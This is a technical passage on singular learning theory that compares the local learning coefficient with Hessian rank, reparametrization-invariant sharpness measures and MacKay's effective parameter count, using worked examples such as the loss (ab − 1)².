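Weight normalization is slightly different because it adds a coordinate, writing a unit's weights as w = s v/‖v‖. Where s is not zero, the length of v has no effect on the loss, so it only multiplies the low-loss volume by a constant and the LLC stays the same. Where s = 0, the LLC can change. For a unit with k weights and loss ‖w‖², the LLC at zero is k/2, but in the new coordinates the loss is s² and the LLC is ½.

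The inverse must also be smooth. For example, a model with one parameter w and loss w² has an LLC of ½. Substituting w = u³ leaves the set of distributions unchanged, because each w corresponds to exactly one u. But the loss is now u⁶, the points with loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/6), and the LLC is 1/6. The inverse, u = w^(1/3), is infinitely steep at zero, so no constant c₂ exists. The LLC therefore depends on how an architecture turns weights into functions, and the same function may have different LLCs in two architectures that can represent exactly the same functions.

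### What does change

The proof allows the low-loss volume at a fixed ε to change by any constant factor. For example, in discs of the same small radius, the low-loss area around (10, 0.1) is about one seventh of that around (1, 1). Only the constant c in the volume law differs between the two points.

In a large network the constant may matter more than the exponent at any tolerance one could use. Suppose a network has a million weights and an LLC of 100,000. Changing to coordinates twice the old ones multiplies every volume by 2 to the power of a million, which adds about 693,000 to log V(ε). At ε = 0.001 the term λ log ε is about −691,000, so the change of units shifts log V(ε) by about as much as the LLC does. At ε = 10⁻³⁰ the shift is still about a tenth of that term.

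The estimator λ̂ is not exactly invariant either, because it draws samples towards w* with a force that depends on ordinary distance. Near the hyperbola, the noiseless value is approximately

λ̂ ≈ ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

where h is the non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian. With a thousand examples and γ = 100, this gives 0.43 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). The gap closes as nβ grows relative to γ. Lau and colleagues also checked the rescaling property numerically, but a numerical check at one setting of γ does not guarantee invariance at another.

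### Hessian rank is invariant too

Sharpness measures fail because they use the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The number of non-zero eigenvalues behaves differently. At a minimum, the chain rule gives the Hessian in the new coordinates as

H̃ = KᵀHK

where K is the Jacobian of the inverse map, from u back to w. Multiplying by an invertible matrix can change every non-zero eigenvalue, but it can't change the rank. The Hessian of (ab − 1)² has rank 1 along the whole hyperbola, from the flattest point to the sharpest.

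The Hessian rank has the same weakness as the LLC. Under w = u³, the loss w² becomes u⁶ and the rank falls from 1 to 0. Away from a minimum the rank isn't invariant at all, because the chain rule adds a term that contains the slope of the loss. For example, L(w) = w has second derivative 0, but substituting w = u + u² gives a second derivative of 2. At a minimum, however, the objection of Dinh and colleagues doesn't apply to the Hessian rank or the parameter count d, so the LLC's immunity to it is no reason to prefer the LLC to either.

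### Repairing sharpness

Several groups responded to the objection by redefining sharpness. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) measures each perturbation relative to the weight it changes. Ordinary sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ. Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise over perturbations with ‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ, where T is the diagonal matrix of the absolute values |wᵢ|. For (ab − 1)², this means replacing a by a(1 + s) and b by b(1 + t) with s² + t² ≤ ρ². On the hyperbola, the loss becomes ((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)², which does not depend on α, so the adaptive sharpness for ρ = 0.1 is 0.021 at every point.

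Kwon and colleagues prove the invariance for any rescaling of the weights that preserves the loss, but it does not extend to other transformations. Where only the product of two matrices matters, as in an attention head, rotating the first matrix and undoing the rotation in the second leaves the function unchanged. But it changes the individual weights, and therefore T, in ways that no longer cancel. T also has no inverse if any weight is exactly zero. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant η to T for stability, which reintroduces an absolute scale and makes the invariance approximate.

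Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the inputs to a layer, which they call features. If a layer multiplies its features φ(x) by a weight matrix W, then adding Aφ(x) to the features has the same effect on the output as adding WA to the weights. Robustness to these feature changes is therefore equivalent to robustness to weight changes that scale with the weights. In the example, where b is the last layer's weight, increasing that layer's feature by a fraction s raises the loss by ½s²b² · ∂²L/∂b². Since ∂²L/∂b² = 2a², the rise is s² at every α. Relative flatness generalizes this product of squared weights and curvature to whole layers.

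Relative flatness is invariant under rescaling of layers and of single units, but it describes only one layer, chosen by the user. It also requires second derivatives. Keskar and colleagues considered the full Hessian of a modern network to require too much computation, and *FAM* (2023) repeats this point before using relative flatness as a penalty during training. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses relative flatness alongside the Fisher–Rao norm, which has the same limited invariance. This norm is wᵀFw, where F is the Fisher matrix. For the model abx, the norm equals 4a²b², which is 4 at every point of the hyperbola.

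*Monge SAM* (2025) gives a more general definition of sharpness, as the largest rise in loss over perturbations δ with δᵀMδ ≤ ρ². Here M is a metric, a matrix that assigns a squared length to every small step. Ordinary sharpness uses the identity matrix, and adaptive sharpness uses a diagonal matrix with entries 1/wᵢ².

Kristiadi and colleagues point out that any metric gives an invariant measure of sharpness if it is transformed along with everything else. They replace the Hessian H with G⁻¹H, where G is the metric, and show that the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of this matrix are the same in all coordinates. For the loss w² with G = 1, the value is 2. In the coordinate u = 10w, the loss is u²/100 and its second derivative is 0.02, but a unit step in u is a step of 0.1 in w, so G becomes 0.01 and the value is again 2. On this account, sharpness appeared to depend on coordinates because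 people left out the metric, having started in coordinates where it was the identity.

This answers only the second half of the objection. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same space with the same metric, so with G equal to the identity the traces remain 4 and 200. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. The sharpness value also depends on the choice of G, and requiring invariance does not narrow that choice. Kristiadi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, because one can match the metric to the optimizer. When they did so for Adam, a training method that scales each weight's steps separately, its minima were much sharper than those of plain stochastic gradient descent.

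The Fisher matrix F seems a natural candidate for the metric because it measures change in the model's distribution rather than in its weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) states that sharpness relative to this metric is the same after any smooth transformation that preserves the network's function. It also cites Nikolai Čencov's theorem that the Fisher metric is the only one with a certain statistical invariance.

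But this requires the inverse of F, which doesn't exist for a model such as abx. One remedy is the pseudoinverse, which inverts F only on the directions where it is not zero. Since F and H coincide at a best parameter of a realizable model, the trace of the pseudoinverse times H is the number of non-zero eigenvalues of H, so the repaired sharpness is the Hessian rank. The usual remedy in practice is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity to F before inverting it. With the loss ½(ab − 1)² and the identity itself added to F, the trace is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1), although both parameters give the same function. Damping makes the result depend on ordinary distance in parameter space again, as the pull γ does in λ̂.

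One can also remove the symmetries before measuring flatness. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point and defines flatness on the resulting quotient space. For abx the quotient has one coordinate, p = ab, and the loss (p − 1)² has second derivative 2 for every α. This requires knowing the symmetries in advance, and they must act regularly, which they do not at a = b = 0. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) works out the symmetries for networks with one hidden layer, which include reordering the hidden units as well as rescaling them. It concludes that part of the degeneracy of the loss surface comes from the representation and not from the predictor. In regular cases, the LLC can be measured without removing the symmetries first. The model p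 and the network abx both have an LLC of ½ at the solution, because the network's extra coordinate, position along the hyperbola, has no effect on the loss.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) cites the limits of such repairs as a reason to prefer the LLC. The criticism is fair for measures that handle only rescaling. Metric-based measures can match the LLC's invariance under changes of coordinates, but they require either a metric that someone must choose or a Fisher matrix that has no inverse.

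### Invariance and generalization

A measure that changes while the function stays the same can't explain how well the function generalizes. Invariance alone isn't enough, though, because the parameter count is invariant but is the same for every solution a network can reach, so it can't explain why some solutions generalize better than others.

Sharpness can fail to predict generalization even without rescaling. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In some settings, they proved that flatness implies generalization. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalized badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness also failed to find solutions that generalized well. In a third kind of setting, some of the flattest solutions again generalized badly, but the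 algorithms still found good ones. The outcome depended on the data distribution and the architecture, so no measure of the loss surface alone could be sufficient in all these cases.

The theorems that connect flatness with generalization rely on assumptions about the data. Petzka and colleagues assume that the labels have no noise, that small changes to the features leave the correct label unchanged, and that the training set represents the distribution well. The bounds in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* rely on assumptions about how well the data cover the distribution locally.

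The LLC's established link to generalization is in Bayesian prediction, where Watanabe's theory relates the learning coefficient to expected error. Lau and colleagues expect the LLC to be useful beyond that setting, but describe its connection with generalization there as unknown. Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness both correlated more strongly with generalization than older measures did in their proponents' own experiments, which is a kind of evidence that invariance can't provide.

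Lau and colleagues also construct a case in which the LLC and simplicity come apart. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

where f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the truth is f₁, the solution is w = 1 and the LLC is ½. If the truth is f₂, the solution is w = 0, the loss rises as w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. No smooth change of coordinates alters either value, yet the lookup table has the lower LLC only because whoever built the model chose the exponent 8.

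## Hessian rank at a degenerate minimum

The Hessian rank r is as invariant as the LLC, and simpler, because it is just the number of non-zero eigenvalues. At a regular minimum r equals d, and the LLC is r/2. The LLC is also r/2 on the hyperbola ab = 6, where the rank is 1 and the LLC is ½. But at the lookup-table solution, where the loss rises as w¹⁶, the rank is 0 and the LLC is 1/16. Whether r/2 is correct at a degenerate minimum depends on how the loss behaves in the directions without curvature.

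### Separating curved directions from flat ones

For an analytic loss, a result called the splitting lemma provides new coordinates near w*. If r of them are called u and the other d − r are called v, the loss becomes

L = L(w*) + u₁² + … + u_r² + R(v)

The remainder R depends only on v. R and its first and second derivatives are zero at w*, and R is nonnegative nearby because w* is a local minimum.

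Finding these coordinates mostly means completing squares. The losses u² + v⁴ and u² − 2uv² + v⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, and both equal v⁴ along the line u = 0. The first is already split, with R = v⁴. The second equals (u − v²)², so taking u − v² as a new coordinate leaves no remainder, and the loss is zero along the parabola u = v². Measuring the loss along straight lines in the directions of the Hessian's zero-eigenvalue eigenvectors therefore isn't enough to find R.

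After the split, the integral behind the free energy, of exp(−N(L − L(w*))), is the product of an integral over u and an integral over v. The first shrinks as N^(−r/2). If λ_R is the exponent of R, the second shrinks as N^(−λ_R), up to logarithms. The exponents add:

λ(w*) = r/2 + λ_R

Lin proves this rule for any sum of two functions that share no variables. The squares contribute no logarithm, so the multiplicity m is that of R alone.

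### When half the rank is exact

If r = d, there is no v, and the LLC is d/2. If R is zero everywhere near w*, then λ_R = 0 and the LLC is exactly r/2. Lau, Murfet and Wei call such models minimally singular in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (2023), the first version of the paper that proposed the LLC. In such models, the points near w* with the same loss as w* form a smooth surface of dimension d − r, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it. The network abx is minimally singular at every point of its hyperbola.

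If R is not zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of zero volume, because it is analytic. The integral of exp(−N R) therefore tends to zero as N grows, so λ_R is positive. The LLC thus equals r/2 at regular and minimally singular minima and exceeds it at all others. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* proves r ≤ 2λ(w*) from the same lemma for any local minimum of an analytic loss, and credits an earlier paper with a sketch of the idea in a footnote.

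### An upper bound from the same split

The rank also limits how large the LLC can be. R can't begin with cubic terms, because a cubic expression that is positive at v is negative at −v, and close to w* it would outweigh all the later terms and push R below zero. R therefore begins at order four or higher, and near w* it is at most C‖v‖⁴ for some constant C. Every v shorter than (ε/C)^(1/4) has R below ε. Those points fill a volume proportional to ε^((d − r)/4), so λ_R is at most (d − r)/4, and

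r/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Each non-zero eigenvalue contributes ½ to the LLC, and each zero eigenvalue contributes between 0 and ¼ on average.

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq published this upper bound in 2024, adapting Watanabe's proof that λ is at most d/2. His first version had a third in place of the quarter because it did not rule out cubic terms. Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out the improvement. Bushnaq had not found the bound in the literature, but a corollary in Lin's 2010 paper already gave an equivalent one. It bounds the threshold of a set of functions by (r + d)/2, where r is the rank of their first derivatives. Lin's threshold is twice the LLC of the sum of the functions' squares, so for a loss of that form, λ ≤ (r + d)/4, which is the same bound.

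Graziani tightens the bound for networks with polynomial activations. If a network has g independent continuous symmetries at w*, one can choose coordinates so that the loss does not depend on g of them. Those coordinates add nothing to the LLC, so the argument applies to the remaining d − g, and the upper bound falls by g/4. A ReLU network has one rescaling symmetry per hidden unit, so the reduction is very small when each unit has hundreds of weights.

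### Four losses in two variables

| Excess loss | r | Lower bound | LLC | m | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
| u² + v⁴ | 1 | ½ | ¾ | 1 | ¾ |
| u² + v⁶ | 1 | ½ | ⅔ | 1 | ¾ |
| u²v² | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 | ½ |

The losses u², u² + v⁴ and u² + v⁶ have the same Hessian at the origin but three different LLCs, so no formula that uses only the Hessian can determine the LLC. The loss u² attains the lower bound and u² + v⁴ attains the upper bound, so neither bound can be improved without information about higher derivatives.

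*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) works out a statistical model whose loss has the form u² + v⁴. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice, and both coins are in fact fair. The parameter θ₁ changes the average chance of heads, and θ₂ moves the coins apart, so that when θ₁ = 0 one lands heads with probability ½ + θ₂ and the other with ½ − θ₂. This changes the chance of two heads only from ¼ to ¼ + θ₂². The excess loss is θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ plus terms that don't affect the LLC, which is ¾.

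Kurumadani's general result gives an exact value in place of a range. Suppose that r parameters change the log-likelihood to first order, and that the other d − r first change it at order k. Then

λ(w*) = ½ (r + (d − r)/k)

so that a parameter of the second kind counts as 1/k of a parameter. The coins have k = 2, and u² + v⁶ corresponds to k = 3. The formula requires that the order-k effect of the flat parameters is never zero and never a combination of the first-order effects of the others. The loss (u − v²)² violates this condition, because a change in u can cancel the effect of v, and its LLC is ½ where the formula would give ¾. The condition also implies that w* is an isolated minimum, so the formula excludes any network with a continuous symmetry unless one first removes the symmetry.

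### Why counting flat directions misleads

At the origin, the Hessian of u²v² is the zero matrix, and an exponent of r/2 = 0 would mean that the low-loss area does not shrink as ε decreases. The area does shrink, because the loss is zero only on the two axes and rises as u⁴ along the diagonal u = v. Levine measured the low-loss area around this crossing of the axes. It is of order √ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is ½ and the multiplicity is 2. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the area is less than one hundredth of the square with corners (±1, ±1).

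The rank also exaggerates the difference between the origin and its neighbours. At (0.1, 0), the loss has curvature in the v direction, so the rank is 1. At the origin the rank drops to 0, as if one more parameter had become free. The LLC is ½ at both points, and the origin differs only by the logarithmic factor.

One might count the dimension of the equal-loss set instead of the zero eigenvalues. If that set is a smooth surface of dimension k, the loss rises at most quadratically away from it, so the LLC is at most (d − k)/2. At a crossing like the one in u²v², the set isn't a smooth surface and has no single number of directions off it. Lau and colleagues show that the count can also go wrong at an isolated minimum, using the excess loss

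K(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ − 1)² (w₁² + w₂²)⁴

The loss is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. The line is minimally singular, with an LLC of ½. The origin is more degenerate, with an LLC of ¼, because the loss near it is approximately the eighth power of the distance, so the area where the loss is below ε is proportional to ε^(1/4). A dimension count makes the origin look less degenerate than the line, because it is an isolated minimum and the count gives 2/2 = 1. With enough data, a Bayesian posterior therefore concentrates at the origin.

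Hessian rank does better than the dimension count in this example, since it is 0 at the origin and 1 on the line, which is the right order. With two parameters, it never puts two minima in the wrong order, because the upper bound on the LLC for r = 0 and the lower bound for r = 1 are both ½. With three parameters it can, since the loss x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ has rank 0 and an LLC of ¾, while x² has rank 1 and an LLC of ½. In general, a minimum of rank r can have a higher LLC than one of rank r′ > r whenever 2r′ < d + r, which allows many reversals in a network where most eigenvalues are zero.

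### What determines the rank in a network

For networks without activation functions, one can calculate the rank. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, study networks that multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with squared error as the loss. They write the Hessian as the sum of two matrices. One is built from the first derivatives of the network's outputs. The other contains the second derivatives of the outputs, weighted by how the remaining errors correlate with the inputs. Suppose that every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows and that the inputs vary in all directions. If the network has p inputs, s outputs and a narrowest layer of width q, with the input and output layers included, the matrix of first derivatives has rank

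q (p + s − q)

A linear network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and 10 outputs has 21,000 weights, and the formula gives 10 × (100 + 10 − 10) = 1,000. At a best fit, the errors no longer correlate with the inputs, so the part of the Hessian that depends on the second derivatives of the network's output vanishes, and the Hessian rank is 1,000. This is also the number of entries in the 10 × 100 matrix that the network computes. The remaining 20,000 directions change the weights without changing this matrix. The minimum is minimally singular, so the LLC is half the rank, 500, compared with d/2 = 10,500.

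Away from a minimum, the errors add to the rank. Singh and colleagues find a total rank of 4,800 for a network of this shape with random initial weights. Their experiments matched this number, and they prove an upper bound close to it. The total rank grows with the sum of the hidden widths, while the number of weights grows with the products of neighbouring widths, so wider networks have a smaller proportion of non-zero eigenvalues. They report that the formulas for linear networks also predict the numerical rank well for ReLU and tanh networks.

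Singh and colleagues interpret the rank as the effective number of parameters, because one can rewrite a quadratic function of rank r using only r variables. This is correct if the loss near w* is quadratic, so that R = 0. Weight matrices that lose rank at the solution can break this condition, and the Hessian rank is then less than 2λ(w*), as in one of the matrix examples in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity*.

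With activation functions, the rank depends on which inputs still produce different activations. The 2022 essay *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* considers a network with one output and k training examples. At a minimum with zero squared error, the rank of the training-loss Hessian equals the number of linearly independent vectors among the k gradients of the output with respect to the weights, one for each example. If two inputs produce the same activations in some layer, their gradients agree for all the weights after that layer, which makes linear dependence more likely.

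A small network shows the effect. Let f(x) = b · ReLU(ax + c), with training inputs −2, −1 and 1. With a = b = 1 and c = 3, the unit is active on all three inputs and the outputs are 1, 2 and 4. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the outputs are 0, 0 and 1, because the ReLU sends both negative inputs to zero. Suppose that in each case these outputs are the correct answers. The gradients with respect to (b, a, c) are then:

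- for c = 3: (1, −2, 1), (2, −1, 1) and (4, 1, 1), which span two dimensions
- for c = 0: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which span one

The network that can't distinguish −2 from −1 has a Hessian of rank 1 instead of 2, and its LLC for the training loss is ½ instead of 1.

Commenters on the essay pointed out limits to its argument. The equality between the two ranks assumes squared error and a perfect fit. For other losses, the Hessian also depends on how the loss curves as a function of the outputs. One commenter warned that "information loss" may be only another name for low rank unless someone defines it independently. In the author's own experiments, on networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the dimension of the solution surface did little to predict which solution training found.

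### Small eigenvalues that are not zero

All of this assumes that one can tell which eigenvalues are zero. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra et al., 2024) notes that the Hessian of a trained network almost certainly has full rank, with many eigenvalues that are very small but not exactly zero. If only exact zeros count, r equals d, and r/2 is the same for every solution.

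The usual remedy is to count only the eigenvalues above some cutoff, but the result may depend heavily on the cutoff. Suppose the i-th largest eigenvalue is 1/i². A cutoff of 10⁻⁴ gives a rank of 100, and a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ gives a rank of 1,000. The spectrum has no gap between large and small eigenvalues, so it gives no reason to prefer either number.

The theoretical LLC has the same difficulty. For the excess loss u² + 10⁻⁶v², the Hessian has full rank and the LLC is 1. But in a disc of radius 0.1, the second term never exceeds 10⁻⁸. At tolerances ε well above that, the low-loss region is a strip across the whole disc with area proportional to ε^(1/2), so a volume measurement would give an exponent of ½. The exponent changes to 1 only below about 10⁻⁸. Choosing an eigenvalue cutoff therefore means choosing which tolerances matter, and every practical measurement of the LLC involves a similar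 choice. For the estimator λ̂, it is the choice of nβ and γ, because λ̂ discounts eigenvalues smaller than about γ/(nβ).

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity* proposes using the estimated LLC to choose the cutoff. Since the rank can't exceed 2λ(w*), the method treats all but the 2λ̂ largest eigenvalues as zero. The test networks had three inputs, one output, GELU activations and one to five hidden layers, and the true function was zero. For each network, the experiment compared five weight settings that compute this function. In every setting, each unit of the last hidden layer had either zero incoming weights or a zero outgoing weight, and the settings differed in how many units had each. The eigenvalues decayed gradually, and 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large ones. For ReLU networks, where the theorem doesn't apply, the results did not clearly support the claim.

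This procedure uses the LLC to determine the rank, so it can't serve as an independent check on the LLC. The guarantee also applies to the theoretical LLC, not the estimate λ̂, which can be too low if the sampler has not run long enough.

### How much the Hessian is worth

Lau and colleagues conclude that counting flat directions cannot account for the degeneracy of neural networks, and that Hessian-based measures do not capture its true nature. Bushnaq agrees that the Hessian doesn't determine the LLC, but argues that the Hessian's eigenvalues give a good idea of the LLC's size, especially if few of them are zero.

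The bounds are close together only when the rank is near the number of parameters. With 1,000 parameters and a rank of 900, the LLC lies between 450 and 475, so using either bound as the estimate gives an error of at most about 5 per cent. With a rank of 100, it lies between 50 and 275. Trained networks resemble the second case much more than the first. Saghir and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which most of the eigenvalues were near zero.

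In the second case, the LLC can lie anywhere in the range. The linear network above has 21,000 weights and a Hessian of rank 1,000, so the bounds place its LLC between 500 and 5,500. The true value is 500. The network's symmetries account for all 20,000 zero eigenvalues, so Graziani's argument lowers the upper bound to 500 as well, and no higher derivatives are needed.

The LLC is harder to find for a tanh network with all its weights at zero. Suppose the network has one input, one output and 100 hidden units, and the true function is zero. Its Hessian is zero, so half the rank gives a lower bound of 0, and the general upper bound for its 200 weights is 50. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives a sharper upper bound for such points and explains it as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of incoming weights of the redundant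 units, here 100. The prices are the orders of the non-zero derivatives of the activation function at zero, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on, with one item at each price. The bound on 2λ(w*) is the largest number of items the budget can buy. Ten items, which use derivatives of tanh up to order 19, cost 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so the LLC is at most 5, a tenth of the general upper bound. This agrees with the exact value known for networks with one input.

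For some purposes, however, the rank is the better quantity. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity* bounds the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover the loss functions of all networks near a global minimum, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory. The bound has the form (1 + A/(τ − ρ))^(2λ(w*)), where A and ρ are constants. The paper presents it as support for the LLC as a complexity measure, but the proof first derives the bound with the rank r in the exponent and then replaces r by 2λ(w*), which is at least as large. The rank version is therefore never weaker, and at a minimum like the one in the tanh network it is much stronger. The bound applies only to radii τ above the threshold ρ, which grows with the size of the neighbourhood. At these radii, movement along the flat directions hardly changes the loss function, so the higher-order terms that separate the LLC from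 r/2 have no effect.

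## Effective parameter counts from the Hessian spectrum

Counting the non-zero eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian requires a cutoff, and the count can change tenfold depending on the choice. An older statistical method instead counts each eigenvalue as a fraction of a parameter, close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones. On a quadratic loss, the LLC estimator λ̂ equals exactly half the sum of these fractions.

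### MacKay's count

David MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) presents a principled way to set the strength of a regularizer, the term that keeps a model's weights small during fitting. The method relies on the number of parameters that the data determine. MacKay credited the framework to Stephen Gull and John Skilling.

Suppose the loss is quadratic and the prior over weights is Gaussian, with variance 1/(nα) in every direction. The constant α is the prior strength per training example. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue h, the n examples contribute a curvature of nh to the log posterior and the prior contributes nα. The posterior variance is therefore 1/(nh + nα), and the data have removed a fraction h/(h + α) of the prior variance. MacKay's count adds up these fractions:

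N_eff = Σ h/(h + α)

A direction with curvature h far above α counts as almost one parameter, a direction with h = α counts as half, and a direction with h = 0 does not count because the data do not constrain it.

The textbook estimate of the noise variance in a regression divides the sum of squared errors by n − d, since each fitted parameter uses up one observation. MacKay divides by n − N_eff instead. He also estimates the prior variance by dividing the sum of the squared weights by N_eff rather than d.

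The fractions remove the hard cutoff, but N_eff still depends on the scale α. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is 1/i², N_eff is about 157 at α = 10⁻⁴ and about 1,570 at α = 10⁻⁶. The number of eigenvalues above a cutoff also grows tenfold when the cutoff is lowered by the same factor. Unlike the cutoff, α has a meaning, since it measures the information in the prior relative to the information in one example.

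At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so each fraction lies between 0 and 1. N_eff therefore can't exceed the Hessian rank r, as *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* points out. Since r is at most 2λ(w*), for any α

N_eff ≤ r ≤ 2λ(w*)

### Effective dimensionality in deep networks

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived MacKay's count under the name "effective dimensionality" to explain double descent. As a network gets wider, its test loss often falls, rises around the width at which the network can just fit the training set, and then falls again. The number of weights grows throughout, so it can't account for the second fall.

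Their main experiment trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at many widths on CIFAR-100, a data set of small images in 100 classes. They approximated N_eff from the 100 largest eigenvalues of the training-loss Hessian. Once the networks were wide enough to reach a training loss near zero, N_eff and test loss both fell as width increased. Among networks with training loss below 0.1, the correlation between N_eff and test loss was 0.94. This was impressive for a quantity computed from training data alone, but the logarithm of a norm of the weights also reached 0.94. An estimate from 100 eigenvalues also can't exceed 100, whatever the other eigenvalues are.

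In a smaller experiment, Maddox and colleagues tested whether moving the weights along the uncounted directions changes a network's predictions. They trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral, then moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the norm of the weight vector, within the span of the 500 flattest eigenvectors. The classifier's label for each point did not change, but a move of 0.1 along the three eigenvectors of highest curvature visibly changed the decision boundary. These results are better evidence than small eigenvalues would be, because the quadratic approximation needn't hold over a distance of 10.

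They also note that reparametrizing the network changes N_eff, so they compare only networks with the same parametrization. The estimate λ̂ also depends on the parametrization.

Later work has mostly changed the matrix or the weighting. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) defines a local count from the Fisher matrix, averaged over a small ball around the trained weights. Its experiments use only the trained weights, without averaging, so the count leaves out directions that change the model there only at second order.

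*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) splits the Hessian as Singh and colleagues do, into a first-derivative part G and an error part Δ. Its effective dimension is the trace of the square of (G + Δ + tI)⁻¹G, where t corresponds to α. If Δ is zero, this is the sum of (g/(g + t))² over the eigenvalues g of G, which is MacKay's sum with every term squared. If the errors contribute more curvature than t, the matrix being inverted may have negative eigenvalues, and the experiments use G alone instead. MacKay's formula has the same problem away from a minimum, where an eigenvalue of −0.9α contributes −9 parameters.

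### What the LLC estimator computes on a quadratic loss

Suppose the training loss is exactly quadratic around w*, with Hessian eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d, and let x₁, …, x_d be the distances from w* along the eigenvectors. Then

L_n(w) − L_n(w*) = ½ Σ hᵢxᵢ²

The estimator of Lau and colleagues draws samples with a probability density proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (nβhᵢ + γ) xᵢ²)

This is a product of independent Gaussians, and xᵢ has variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). The average rise in loss is therefore ½ Σ hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives

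λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ)

Dividing the numerator and denominator of each fraction by nβ gives hᵢ/(hᵢ + α), where α = γ/(nβ). The estimator therefore equals half of MacKay's count, with the pull towards w* in place of the prior.

Suppose a model has four parameters with Hessian eigenvalues 1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0, the number of training examples n is one million, and γ = 1. With β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400.

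| h | nβh | Contribution to λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72,400 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 724 | 0.499 |
| 0.00001 | 0.724 | 0.210 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is about 1.21. The loss is quadratic and its Hessian has three positive eigenvalues, so the theoretical LLC is r/2 = 1.5, compared with d/2 = 2. The 0.29 difference between the sum and the theoretical LLC is not sampling error, so running the sampler longer would not remove it.

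Almost all of it comes from the third eigenvalue. An eigenvalue contributes ¼, half of its full value, at the changeover point α = γ/(nβ), here about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. An eigenvalue ten times larger contributes 0.45 and one ten times smaller contributes 0.05, so the transition covers about two powers of ten. It would take about 15 million examples for the eigenvalue 0.00001 to reach nine tenths of its full contribution. Changing γ has a similar effect. With γ = 0.01, λ̂ is 1.49, and with γ = 100 it is 0.94.

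λ̂ also depends on β. An ordinary Bayesian posterior for the same million examples has β = 1. With the same Gaussian pull as its prior, half of MacKay's count would be 1.45. Setting β = 1/log n makes λ̂ resolve small eigenvalues only as well as it would with 72,400 examples at β = 1.

In a network with a long tail of small eigenvalues, λ̂ can depend heavily on the scale γ/(nβ). Suppose a million parameters have eigenvalues 1/i². Since all of these are positive, the LLC is 500,000, but for a million examples λ̂ is about 211 with γ = 1 and about 21 with γ = 100. Here λ̂ indicates how many directions are stiffer than γ/(nβ), which may be what we want to know, but λ̂ is a poor estimate of the theoretical LLC. Comparisons between networks therefore need the same n, β and γ, and even then they hold only at that scale.

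### Directions with no curvature

A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ adds ¼ to the LLC but nothing to MacKay's count, however small α is, because the Hessian describes the loss only at w* itself. For a million examples, the direction contributes 0.25 to the estimator λ̂ with γ = 1 and 0.22 with γ = 100. The samples typically lie about 0.04 from w*, where w⁴ is large enough to affect the loss at this value of nβ.

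The LLC is always at least half of MacKay's count at α = γ/(nβ), but the estimate λ̂ can be smaller. For example, take the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, whose second derivative at the minimum is 0.02, with nβ = 100 and γ = 0.01. Half of MacKay's count is 0.50, but λ̂ is about 0.27, because the samples spread to about 0.18 from the minimum and the quartic term is the larger one beyond 0.1. λ̂ and half of MacKay's count agree when the loss is quadratic over the region the sampler covers. If the sampler has run long enough, a difference in either direction means that the loss isn't quadratic there.

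### The Laplace approximation

MacKay's count comes from a method for computing the free energy called the Laplace approximation. One replaces the loss near the best-fitting parameter ŵ by its quadratic expansion, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer:

F_n ≈ n L_n(ŵ) − log φ(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det H

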